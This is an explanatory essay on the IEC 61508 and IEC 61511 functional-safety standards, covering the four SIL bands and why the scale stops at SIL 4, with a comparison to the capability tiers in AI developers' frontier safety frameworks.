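# The SIL 4 ceiling and open-ended AI safety levels

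## What do safety integrity levels and AI safety levels measure?

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade of reliability that engineers assign to a protective function in a chemical plant, a railway signalling system or any other installation that could hurt people. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines four grades, of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Since 2023 several companies that build large AI models have adopted their own graded schemes, which require particular safeguards when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Both kinds of scheme require stronger protection against greater danger, but they grade different things. The engineering scale also stops at SIL 4, while the AI schemes have left their highest tiers, or the safeguards for those tiers, unspecified.

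The engineering scale grew out of a worry about software. Until the 1980s, plant protection systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) recounts that when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they could trust them with safety, because software was harder to verify than wiring and a fault in it could lie hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. Industry and the standards bodies responded with the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), and the process industry, machinery makers and others work to standards derived from it.

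### Hazard, risk and safety function

In a steel vessel that holds gas under pressure, the pressurised gas is the hazard, which the standard defines as a potential source of harm. The hazard is present even when nothing goes wrong. Lundteigen gives the example of a washing machine, where the rotating drum is a hazard throughout the wash but can injure someone only if the door is open while it turns.

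Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. This definition is loose because it leaves open who must accept the risk. Ladkin (2008) notes in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* that more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, yet Germans kept driving, so the roads were safe if the definition is taken literally. In practice, a regulator, company or industry sets a numerical limit. According to Lundteigen, the offshore oil and gas industry often uses once in 10,000 years as the limit for losing a main safety feature, such as the control room or escape routes, and the limit for any single event that could cause such a loss is often ten times stricter.

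A safety function is an action by a protective system that brings a hazardous process to a safe state or keeps it there. IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, gives an example for a pressure vessel: to prevent a rupture, a valve should open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and the function should meet SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150. Engineers derive the action (which valve, how fast, at what pressure) from a hazard analysis. They derive how dependable the function must be from a risk assessment, and the SIL concerns only this dependability. Strictly speaking, the SIL is therefore a property of the safety function, not of the vessel it protects.

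Guarding against a hazard is only one way to deal with it. An introductory guide, *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), treats other means of eliminating or reducing hazards, such as inherently safe design, as of primary importance. In Ladkin's example of a level crossing, designers who cannot be sure that the barriers will always come down for a train can build a road bridge over the railway instead, which removes the need for barriers.

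### The four bands

Many safety functions act only in an emergency that occurs less than once a year on average. For these, the standard uses the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not act when it is needed. Other functions are needed more often or run continuously as part of normal operation, as some railway signalling does. For those, the standard uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

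| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A continuously working SIL 4 function may therefore fail dangerously once every 100 million to 1 billion hours (a billion hours is about 114,000 years). The two columns are equally strict at one demand a year, although the hourly one looks far stricter. Engineers commonly count a year as roughly 10,000 hours, as Ladkin mentions, so a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour comes to about 0.01 dangerous failures a year. A waiting function with a failure probability of 0.01 and one demand a year also averages 0.01 dangerous failures a year.

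The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the probability of failure on demand. If the pressure in the vessel gets too high *D* times a year and the safety function fails with probability *p* each time, the harmful event happens *D* × *p* times a year. The function therefore cuts the frequency by a factor of *D* / (*D* × *p*), or 1/*p*. In Lundteigen's example, the failure probability is 0.005 and there is one demand a year, so the harmful event happens about once in 200 years. The factor is 200, which is in the SIL 2 band. For IEC's vessel, the factor of 150 allows a failure probability of about 0.0067, which is also SIL 2.

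In an IEC example, a hazard would kill one person about every ten years without protection. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years. The function reduces only the frequency of the event, which still kills one person when it happens.

Designers also use this arithmetic in reverse, to get from the risk to the SIL. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank exceeds its design limit once in five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The protection as a whole has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 10,000 / 5, or 2,000. A single safety function could do this with a failure probability below 0.0005, which puts it at SIL 3. Or the designers could combine a function that fails once in 100 demands with another device that fails once in 20, since 100 × 20 is also 2,000. (The multiplication holds only if the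 two fail independently.) In that design Lundteigen gives the function only SIL 2. The tank and its contents are the same in both designs, and the SIL differs because the designers have divided the risk reduction differently.

The SIL scale has a lower and an upper limit. A function that needs to cut risk by less than a factor of ten has no SIL. Ladkin reports that the software engineer Martyn Thomas complained about this lower limit in the hourly version of the scale. A function that is allowed to fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours can be critical and hard to build, Thomas argued, but the standard offers no guidance on building it because it falls below SIL 1. At the upper end, IEC sets the limit for a single electronic safety system at a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ on demand or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and a design that needs greater reliability than this must be rethought.

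### Failures by wear and failures by mistake

Engineers can count some kinds of failure in tests. Valves stick and relays wear out, for example. Engineers call these random hardware failures, and with enough records of similar parts they can estimate how often they occur.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance. If someone had written 3.6 bar into the specification of the vessel's trip where 2.6 was right, every copy of the device, including any spare, would open too late on every demand, however well made its parts. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random failures, and the importance of systematic failures in more complex systems later led to the idea of the SIL.

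The British Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems, and IEC reproduces the results. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so roughly two thirds of the failures originated before the systems entered service. Later changes accounted for another 20%, and operation and maintenance for the remaining 15%. The sample is small, and a collection of incidents cannot show how often control systems fail, but better components alone probably would not have prevented most of these incidents.

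Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of a mistake that nobody has found, and IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It instead sets requirements for the development process, the software tools and the checking, which become stricter at higher SILs. Developers who meet all the requirements may claim to have achieved the target for their function. Lundteigen thinks engineers need the SIL alongside the probability because the probability leaves out some kinds of failure and rests on uncertain data, and because the SIL indicates how much effort is required of a design team.

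Writing about the first edition, Ladkin objected to this arrangement because nobody had ever shown a link between a particular development technique and a particular level of software quality, let alone across four bands bounded by powers of ten. He added that many thoughtful engineers considered the SIL requirements flawed beyond repair. His objection seems strong as a point about proof. When a function that includes software is certified to SIL 3, the claim rests partly on calculation from failure data and partly on the belief that careful work leaves few mistakes. Still, the SIL specifies how rarely the protection may fail, even where the evidence that it meets that requirement is indirect.

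### Capability tiers in AI

A frontier framework is a policy in which an AI developer links the dangerous capabilities of its models to safeguards. It usually requires the developer to have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model with a given capability, or in some cases before developing it further. A capability tier is the level of ability that triggers this requirement. One tier might cover models that give substantial help to a person with little training who wants to make a biological weapon. The matching safeguards might include filters that block such requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

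Anthropic calls its grades AI Safety Levels (ASL), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. An ASL is a set of safeguards, whereas High and Critical describe what a model can do, but both developers choose safeguards based on the model's capabilities.

### Grading the protection and grading the hazard

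In the pressure vessel analogy, the AI model is the vessel, and the filters and security measures are the relief valve. A High rating describes how dangerous the vessel's contents are and comes with a list of valves. A SIL instead describes how rarely a valve may fail, so a reader can't tell from "SIL 2" alone whether the vessel holds steam or chlorine.

A safety function can have a low SIL even when the hazard it guards against is grave. The dead man's handle on British trains applies the emergency brakes if the driver lets go. Ladkin estimates that drivers become incapacitated less than once a year across the whole system, so a SIL 4 handle would fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. He considers that needlessly strict and thinks SIL 2 or SIL 3 would be enough. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall in New South Wales had a heart attack, a similar device failed to apply the brakes, and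 seven people died, including the driver. The SIL is kept down because the device is rarely needed, whereas a scale that graded hazards by how many people they could kill would rank a runaway train much higher.

To set a SIL, engineers need to know how often harm would occur without the safety function and how often society will tolerate it. The first number can be missing even in old industries. Ladkin, drawing on work by Derek Fowler, gives the example of air traffic control, which has always had controllers, so no statistics exist for modern traffic without them. Testing what an AI model can do provides neither number. A test can show that a model can help with an attack, but not how many people would try, how many would succeed or how many successes society would tolerate. A capability tier does not itself include a SIL, but a developer could add something like one by estimating these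 numbers and setting a permitted failure rate for each tier's safeguards.

Lundteigen says the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit an AI system to form part of the protection, partly because training data give only an implicit specification and nobody can review a trained model as they would ordinary code. Work on a new international standard for such uses is under way. In the comparison with capability tiers, the AI model is instead the thing that needs guarding.

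Both kinds of scale raise the question of what should happen when a hazard calls for more protection than anyone can show. If a vessel's pressure runs too high once a year, and its contents are so toxic that the regulator will tolerate only one rupture in a million years, the protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of a million. That is ten times the most that SIL 4 allows for one safety function. An AI model reaches a comparable point when its capabilities put it in a tier for which nobody can yet specify adequate safeguards or demonstrate that they work.

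## What does IEC 61508 require when SIL 4 is not enough?

IEC 61508 has no SIL 5 for a vessel that needs a risk reduction factor of a million. Engineers have to reconsider the plant's design well before they reach SIL 4's limit of 100,000. As soon as their analysis calls for a SIL 4 function, they have to look for a design that relies less on electronics.

The SIL 4 limit applies to the risk reduction claimed for a single system. It doesn't cap the total, so several independent measures can together reduce risk by a factor of a million or more. Making the hazard smaller is only one of the options the standard accepts, so it is wrong to shorten the rule to "above SIL 4, you must make the hazard smaller", as people sometimes do.

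### What counts as a single system

IEC notes that a single system does not necessarily mean a single channel. For example, one protective system could have three pressure sensors, two controllers and two shut-off valves. The duplicates may help the system reach SIL 4, but SIL 4 is still the limit.

IEC also explains in a note that the limit of one failure in 100,000 demands represents what engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems, such as those with programmable electronics. Simple devices might do better. "Currently" here refers to 2010, and the figures go back to the 1998 edition. The limit is therefore a judgement about the state of the technology, and a later edition could change it.

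According to IEC, protection usually comes from several systems that use different technologies (mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic, electrical and so on), and designers are expected to consider the whole combination. Lundteigen adds passive measures, such as firewalls, dikes around tanks and distance between dangerous equipment, as well as alarm procedures and evacuation plans. None of these needs a SIL, but they still count towards the total protection to the extent that someone can justify their contribution.

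### The duty to reconsider

The rule on SIL 4 belongs to the step that IEC calls allocation, in clause 7.6 of Part 1. By this point the engineers have analysed the hazards and worked out how much risk reduction the plant needs, and they now divide it among the available measures. If the division leaves an electronic system with a SIL 4 function, they must reconsider the application before they accept it. They have to examine whether

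- they could add other protective measures that do not rely on electronics,
- they could make the consequence less severe, or
- they could make the consequence less likely.

Each option changes a different term in the same calculation. Suppose that dangerous demands arise *D* times a year, that the regulator tolerates *T* harmful events a year, and that the other protective measures together supply a factor of *M*. The electronic function then needs a risk reduction factor of

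*D* / (*T* × *M*)

A new relief valve or dike increases *M*. A less severe accident usually increases *T*, because regulators tolerate small accidents more often than large ones. Removing a cause of the pressure rise lowers *D*. (Engineers can also make the harm less likely after the event has begun, for example by keeping people out of the area, which works like another factor in *M*.)

If the designers still think they need the SIL 4 function after the required review, they may keep it, provided that they carry out a further risk assessment using a quantitative method. This assessment must account for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several protections at once. It covers failures that the SIL 4 system shares with other safety systems and with any equipment whose breakdown would require the SIL 4 system to act. For example, a plant might use the same model of pressure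 sensor for everyday control and for the emergency trip. If a fault in that model makes it read too low, the controller lets the pressure rise and the trip does not activate.

The extra analysis can support only a SIL 4 claim, so it can't justify a design that needs a risk reduction factor above 100,000 from one function. The designers have to lower the requirement or use another measure to provide part of the risk reduction.

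### The ceiling in a risk graph

The same limit appears in risk graphs, which engineers use when they don't want to calculate frequencies. Part 5 of IEC 61508 describes them in an annex that is guidance, so a company may use another method.

A risk graph is a decision tree. The engineer first chooses the severity of the consequence, from a minor injury to the deaths of very many people. The engineer then chooses how much of the time people are in the danger zone, whether they might be able to escape, and how likely the unwanted event would be without the protection under consideration. Most paths end at a SIL from 1 to 4, and the mildest end at no special requirement.

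In IEC's example graph, if very many people could die and the event is relatively likely, the result is "b", which means "a single electronic safety system is not sufficient". For the same consequence, the result is SIL 4 if the event is less likely and SIL 3 at the lowest likelihood.

The letter "b" does not show how far beyond SIL 4 the plant is. A plant that needs a factor of 200,000 and one that needs 20 million could both get it. In either case, the engineer has to add a different kind of protection or change the plant so that one of the answers that led to the result changes. The company or its regulator also has to calibrate the graph by choosing the frequencies that words like "relatively likely" correspond to. Two companies with different calibrations could get different results for identical vessels, one SIL 4 and the other "b".

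### The stricter rule for process plants

Chemical plants, refineries and offshore platforms use a derived standard, IEC 61511. Its first edition, IEC's *Safety instrumented systems for the process industry sector* (2003), has a separate clause on SIL 4 that forbids assigning an instrumented system any function above that level. The clause describes single SIL 4 functions as rare in the process industry and requires designers to avoid them where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and to maintain for the life of the plant. If the analysis results in a SIL 4 function, the designers must consider a more inherently safe process or additional layers of protection.

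Under the 2003 rule, designers who kept a SIL 4 function could justify it in two ways. They could demonstrate explicitly, through analysis and testing, that the function met its target. Or they could show extensive operating experience with the components in a similar environment, together with enough failure data to support the hardware claim. The second way looks weaker because good records for a valve and a controller would not expose a wrong trip pressure in the specification, and specifications were the largest source of failure in the British incidents.

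The 2003 edition also let designers combine systems with lower SILs, such as a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system in place of one at SIL 3. A team that needed to reduce risk by a factor of 50,000 could therefore avoid the clause on SIL 4 by splitting the reduction between a SIL 3 and a SIL 2 system, so that no single function was rated SIL 4.

The 2016 edition closed this route. Its clause 9.2.5 requires the review whenever instruments must reduce risk by a factor of more than 10,000, whether through one safety system, several, or a safety system together with the plant's ordinary control system. (The clause gives the hourly equivalent as a failure frequency above 10⁻⁸, presumably a slip for "below", since a higher failure frequency is easier to achieve.) The list of options is also longer. It begins with changes to the process, vessels or pipework that remove or reduce the hazard at its source, and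 it gives reducing the amount of hazardous material as an example of how to make the consequence less severe.

If the plant still needs a risk reduction of more than 10,000 from its instruments after the review, clause 9.2.6 has the designers consider using several layers, each with modest requirements. The layers must be independent, or the designers must show that the remaining dependence is small compared with the risk reduction they need. IEC's example of dependence is two safety systems that have different sensors and controllers but act through the same shut-off valve, or through two valves of a similar type. A standby controller does not count as independent of the main one either, because the two share firmware and some of their electronics.

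The timing of maintenance tests also affects the chance that two systems will both have failed. Faults in a dormant system stay hidden until somebody tests it, so the chance that it has failed grows between tests. If technicians test two systems on the same day, both are most likely to have failed just before the next test. For faults that arise at a constant low rate, the average chance that both have failed is then a third higher than the product of their separate averages. Staggering the tests avoids this increase, and IEC observes that common-cause failure is then normally the dominant factor, even with several independent layers.

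Finally, clause 9.2.7 requires a quantitative assessment of these dependencies whenever the instruments together provide a risk reduction factor above 10,000, however the designers have divided it among them. The process industry therefore starts its review at the SIL 4 threshold, but applies that threshold to the instruments as a group.

Both standards are likely to change. IEC circulated a committee draft of a third edition of IEC 61508 in 2022, and Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, warned that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. In 2025, IEC issued a draft of Part 1 for voting. IEC lists clarifications about artificial intelligence, human factors and security among the significant changes. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association describes the second edition as the published one and expects the third in early 2027, so the 2010 rule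 on SIL 4 still applies, though the final text could alter it. A new bundle of all the parts of IEC 61511, the process standard, came out in June 2026, but Lundteigen's course text, which she updated in July, still uses the 2016 edition of Part 1.

### A worked example

The pressure in a vessel of toxic liquid might rise dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, while the regulator tolerates one release in ten million years. That demand rate is realistic. If the pressure rises because the ordinary control system fails, the 2003 edition does not let designers assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour unless they have built that system to the standard. With about 10,000 hours in a year, this comes to 0.1 failures a year.

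The plant needs a risk reduction factor of 0.1 / 0.0000001, or 1,000,000. The designers may not claim this much for any single electronic system, so they consider their options.

The engineers start with a mechanical relief device that opens at a set pressure and sends the contents to a safe place. It fails once in 100 demands and shares no parts with the electronic trip. The trip must therefore reduce the risk by a further factor of 10,000. They then find that the process can run with much less liquid in the vessel. With less liquid, a release would kill far fewer people, and the regulator will accept one release in a million years, so the trip needs a factor of only 1,000.

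| Design | Tolerable releases per year | Factor from relief device | Factor left for the electronic trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vessel | 10⁻⁷ | none | 1,000,000 | Ten times beyond SIL 4 |
| With relief device | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 10,000 | Top of SIL 3 |
| With relief device and smaller inventory | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1,000 | Top of SIL 2 |

IEC 61511 places a risk reduction factor of exactly 10,000 in SIL 3 and one of exactly 1,000 in SIL 2. The designers could therefore have complied with the rule by adding only the relief device and leaving the full inventory in the vessel, but they would have had no margin. If the relief device turned out to reduce risk by a factor of only 90, the trip would need a factor of about 11,100, which is SIL 4 and requires the review. With the smaller inventory alone, the trip would have needed a factor of 100,000, the upper limit of SIL 4.

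The benefit of a smaller inventory depends on the regulator. The example assumes the tolerable frequency rises tenfold, which would be correct if the regulator accepts an accident with ten deaths ten times as often as one with a hundred. Halving the liquid might not save anyone if the remaining half would still poison everyone on the site, so the designers have to model the release before they can claim a higher *T*.

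The arithmetic also relies on the relief device and the trip failing independently, but IEC mentions that material from the process can plug both relief valves and sensors. Suppose such plugging disables both protections on one demand in 10,000, in addition to their separate failures. Without plugging, both fail on 0.01 × 0.001 of demands, or one in 100,000. With it, both fail on about 11 demands in 100,000. At 0.1 demands a year, that means a release about once in 90,000 years, eleven times as often as the regulator tolerates.

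Designers could easily overlook a fault this rare. The trip in the final design needs a risk reduction factor of only 1,000, so the strict clause on quantitative analysis does not apply, and the 2016 edition allows a qualitative assessment of common causes. A team could list plugging as a concern, correctly judge it unlikely, and still miss the target by a factor of eleven. For a total risk reduction of 100,000, it seems wise to do the calculation whether or not the clause requires it.

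### Inherently safer design

Unlike the relief device, the smaller inventory reduces risk without adding protection. Engineers call this inherently safer design, an idea that owes most to Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer. In 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane escaped from a plant at Flixborough in England and exploded, killing 28 people. Only a small part of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass through the plant, so the operators had to keep a large amount hot and circulating. Many engineers responded by asking for better protection. Kletz asked why the plant had to contain so much of the liquid, and he gave his answer in the title of a 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak".

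Engineers usually sum up his approach in four verbs:

- **Minimise:** keep less of the dangerous material. A small reactor that runs continuously can replace a large one that works in batches, and a plant can use up a toxic intermediate as it is made instead of storing it.
- **Substitute:** use a less dangerous material or reaction, such as a water-based solvent in place of a flammable one.
- **Moderate:** keep the material but handle it in a milder form, for instance diluted, or cold enough that little of it evaporates in a spill.
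- **Simplify:** leave fewer opportunities for error. If a vessel is strong enough for the highest pressure that the process can produce, it may not need a pressure trip at all.

Minimising and substituting mostly reduce severity, which raises the tolerable frequency *T*. Simplifying mostly reduces the number of demands, *D*. For overpressure, a strong vessel can bring *D* close to zero, and then there is no need to determine which SIL the trip needs.

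IEC gives these measures different weight in its two standards. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 describes an inherently safe process as the best way to achieve safety in most situations, with protective systems for any remaining risk. IEC 61508, which has to suit railways and machinery as well as chemical plants, says in its introduction that designers may adopt inherently safe principles, and its review of SIL 4 does not rank the options. A designer can therefore follow the rule in IEC 61508 by adding a relief valve without reducing the inventory, though Kletz would have objected to adding the valve first.

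His order makes sense because a trip has to work when it is needed, after years of testing, repairs and staff changes, and somebody may have bypassed it for maintenance. It also responds only to the event its designers had in mind. The pressure trip in the example does nothing if a forklift truck breaks a pipe or a weld corrodes through, whereas the smaller inventory also limits the harm from those accidents and from ones nobody thought of. The calculation leaves out this advantage because it considers one hazardous event at a time, so a tenfold gain from a smaller inventory counts the same as a tenfold gain from a better trip.

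Inherently safer design can also move a hazard somewhere else. A site that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, each with a hose to connect and a lorry on a public road. A substitute that does not burn may be poisonous. The most useful changes cost least while the plant is still being designed, but a SIL calculation often comes later, when the vessels are already on order. IEC's qualification that processes should be inherently safe "where reasonably practicable" allows for all of these objections. A company that would rather just buy another valve can also rely on it, which may be why the 2016 edition made looking for changes at the source a compulsory part of the review.

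## Why does the integrity scale stop at SIL 4?

The IEC says the SIL 4 limit represents what engineers can currently achieve. Researchers in software reliability give another reason, which is that nobody can confirm such a low failure rate before a system goes into service, even if the system achieves it. Designers can look for evidence in tests, redundant channels and the quality of the development work. For complex software that runs continuously, this evidence usually supports only claims well below SIL 4.

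### How long a test would take

Suppose a system runs continuously and fails dangerously at random, at a constant rate of *r* failures per hour. The probability that it survives *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). A tester who has seen no failures wants to conclude, with confidence *C*, that the true rate is no worse than *r*. The test must therefore be long enough that a system with rate *r* would survive it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

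e^(−*rt*) = 1 − *C*

*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6. The strict end of SIL 4 is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, so the test would take about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years. Lowering the confidence to 95% only shortens the test to 3 billion hours.

The formula also works for a function that waits for an emergency, with demands in place of hours and the probability of failure on demand in place of *r*. IEC gave the results for all four levels in the 2000 edition of Part 7, as guidance on judging software by its operating history. At 99% confidence they are:

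| SIL | Demands without failure | Hours without failure | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 4.6 million | 525 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 46 million | 5,250 |
| 3 | 46,000 | 460 million | 52,500 |
| 4 | 460,000 | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

These figures are for the strict end of each band. A developer aiming only for the weak end would need a tenth of the time, which for SIL 4 is still 52,500 years.

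IEC lets developers add up the hours run by copies of the software at different sites if the copies are identical, the sites use them in a similar way and their staff reliably record failures. A thousand copies would still have to run for 525 years. The test inputs must also resemble those in service, which is hard to arrange when attackers choose the inputs, as they do with AI safeguards.

The table assumes that nothing fails during the test. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 6.6/*r* hours instead of 4.6/*r*. If the developers then repair the software, they have a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures would give confidence that this had not happened.

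In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy of the system would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

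They also examined a possible shortcut, in which developers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, fit a curve and extrapolate to the rate they need. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the most favourable of the experiment's six programs, finding the last bug would take 45,000 years.

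The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### What a perfect record supports

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how confident someone should be after a test with no failures. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the test. For a person who starts with no opinion at all, the probability that a system with *t*₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another *t* hours is

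*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives even odds of another thousand, but only about one chance in a million of a billion hours without failure.

Prior evidence can raise these odds. In the simplest version of their formula, this evidence counts as *b* hours of earlier operation without failure, and the period the system has even odds of surviving becomes *b* + *t*₀. If the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, *b* has to be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence must come from somewhere other than the test. Ladkin asks why anyone with such good prior reasons for confidence would bother with the test.

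Testing is much more practical for functions that act only in an emergency. A team that could simulate one demand a minute would run the 460,000 demands needed for SIL 4 in about 320 days. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can measure very low failure rates if a system receives inputs slowly in service but testers can supply them much faster. If the system received one input a month and each took a tenth of a second to test, their million-year test would take 16 days. They set this case aside because they were studying fast controllers, such as flight control computers, which process ten or more inputs a second.

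Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this has made very large simulated tests feasible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct. If the specification gives the vessel's trip pressure as 3.6 bar when it should be 2.6, a marking program based on that specification will pass a trip set to 3.6 bar in all 460,000 tests.

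The limit that testing imposes varies from system to system. Ladkin reports the 1993 result as a barrier at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and others have quoted similar numbers for the probability of failure on demand. Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and the money available for tests.

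### Why redundancy falls short

Engineers often build reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001). This would be ten times better than the SIL 4 limit.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both.

- Shared failures occur on 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 5 in 100,000.
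- Separate failures coincide on (0.95 × 0.001)² of demands, or about 0.09 in 100,000.

The pair therefore fails about 5 times in 100,000 demands, fifty times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because almost all the remaining failures are shared. To approach one failure in a million demands, the designers would have to show that shared causes account for well under 0.1% of each channel's failures. That would take evidence about events rarer than one in a million demands, which they had hoped redundancy would make unnecessary.

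Channels in one system often share a room, a maintenance crew and a specification, so one problem can make them all fail. This is a good reason to apply the SIL 4 limit to a whole system, however many channels it has. IEC lists air-conditioning faults, fire, flooding and electromagnetic interference among the causes that can defeat redundancy. It also warns that channels with different software can fail together because of a mistake in their common specification.

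If both channels run the same program, they share all of its design faults. The usual remedy is to have separate teams write different versions and a voting device compare the outputs. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails if at least two of them fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, each with probability *p*, the system fails with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3 in a trillion. At one input a second, this is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, at the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Without the assumption of independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

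Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In the best-known one, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, and they failed together so much more often than independent versions would that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini note that in this and similar experiments, using different versions still made the system more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently.

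Programmers can make similar mistakes even when they work apart. Littlewood and Strigini add that versions would tend to fail together even if the teams did not influence one another, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one demand in 1,000. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

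A developer might still hope to show that a particular set of versions is an exception. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim about three failures in 10 billion hours, though the true rate would be more than 300 times higher. Testing can detect strong dependence between failures, but not establish that the dependence is weak enough for a system this reliable.

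### What development methods can show

The IEC addresses systematic failures, whose rate nobody can calculate, by requiring careful development. A good development method could in principle also provide the strong prior evidence that tests do not provide.

How much confidence a development method provides depends on its record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* past products of a method have met their reliability targets, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This assumes that each project is an independent trial and that the assessor started with no opinion about the method. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the next product misses its target. Counting those ten successes would first require evidence that the products had met their targets, and for very low failure rates this takes many hours of operation.

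Ladkin says that safety-critical software typically contains about one error per thousand lines, and that some organisations achieve one per 25,000 with mathematically based development methods. At the better rate, a program of 50,000 lines would have two errors. Because it is rarely possible to bound the effects of an error in advance, he would assume that any error could cause a dangerous failure. He therefore sees a wide gap between measured software quality and the failure rates that SIL 3 requires, let alone SIL 4.

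Mathematical proof can rule out some errors, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that proofs can contain mistakes. A proof also applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real plant.

Ladkin objected that nobody has shown a link between development methods and the numerical bands. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini went further. They found it astonishing that people who rely on IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what developers may claim about a system because they followed the practices for its SIL. They think stricter practices for more critical software are a reasonable way to get good results, but they see such practices as evidence that a program may have no faults at all rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. A developer could be 90% sure that a program is free of dangerous faults and have no idea how often it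 would fail if it did have such faults.

Ladkin would prefer to let developers choose their own methods and make them demonstrate the quality of the result. But he accepts that this leads back to the question of what could count as good evidence. The IEC's guidance has the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

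These arguments justify having a ceiling better than they justify placing it at SIL 4. If the scale included only failure rates that evidence can support, the hourly version for complex software would probably stop around SIL 1 or below it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Ladkin similarly expects that any scheme that ties evidence to failure rates will have to use much higher rates than those in the SIL table. The present limit looks like a convention based on both what industries need and what they can prove.

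### Aviation's one in a billion

Commercial aviation seems to contradict this. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited a US Federal Aviation Administration circular and described its requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The hourly SIL scale ends at the same rate.

The requirement is reasonable. Over a 30-year life, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly about 100 million hours. If one critical system fails catastrophically on average once in a billion hours, the chance of such a failure somewhere in the fleet is about 10%, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

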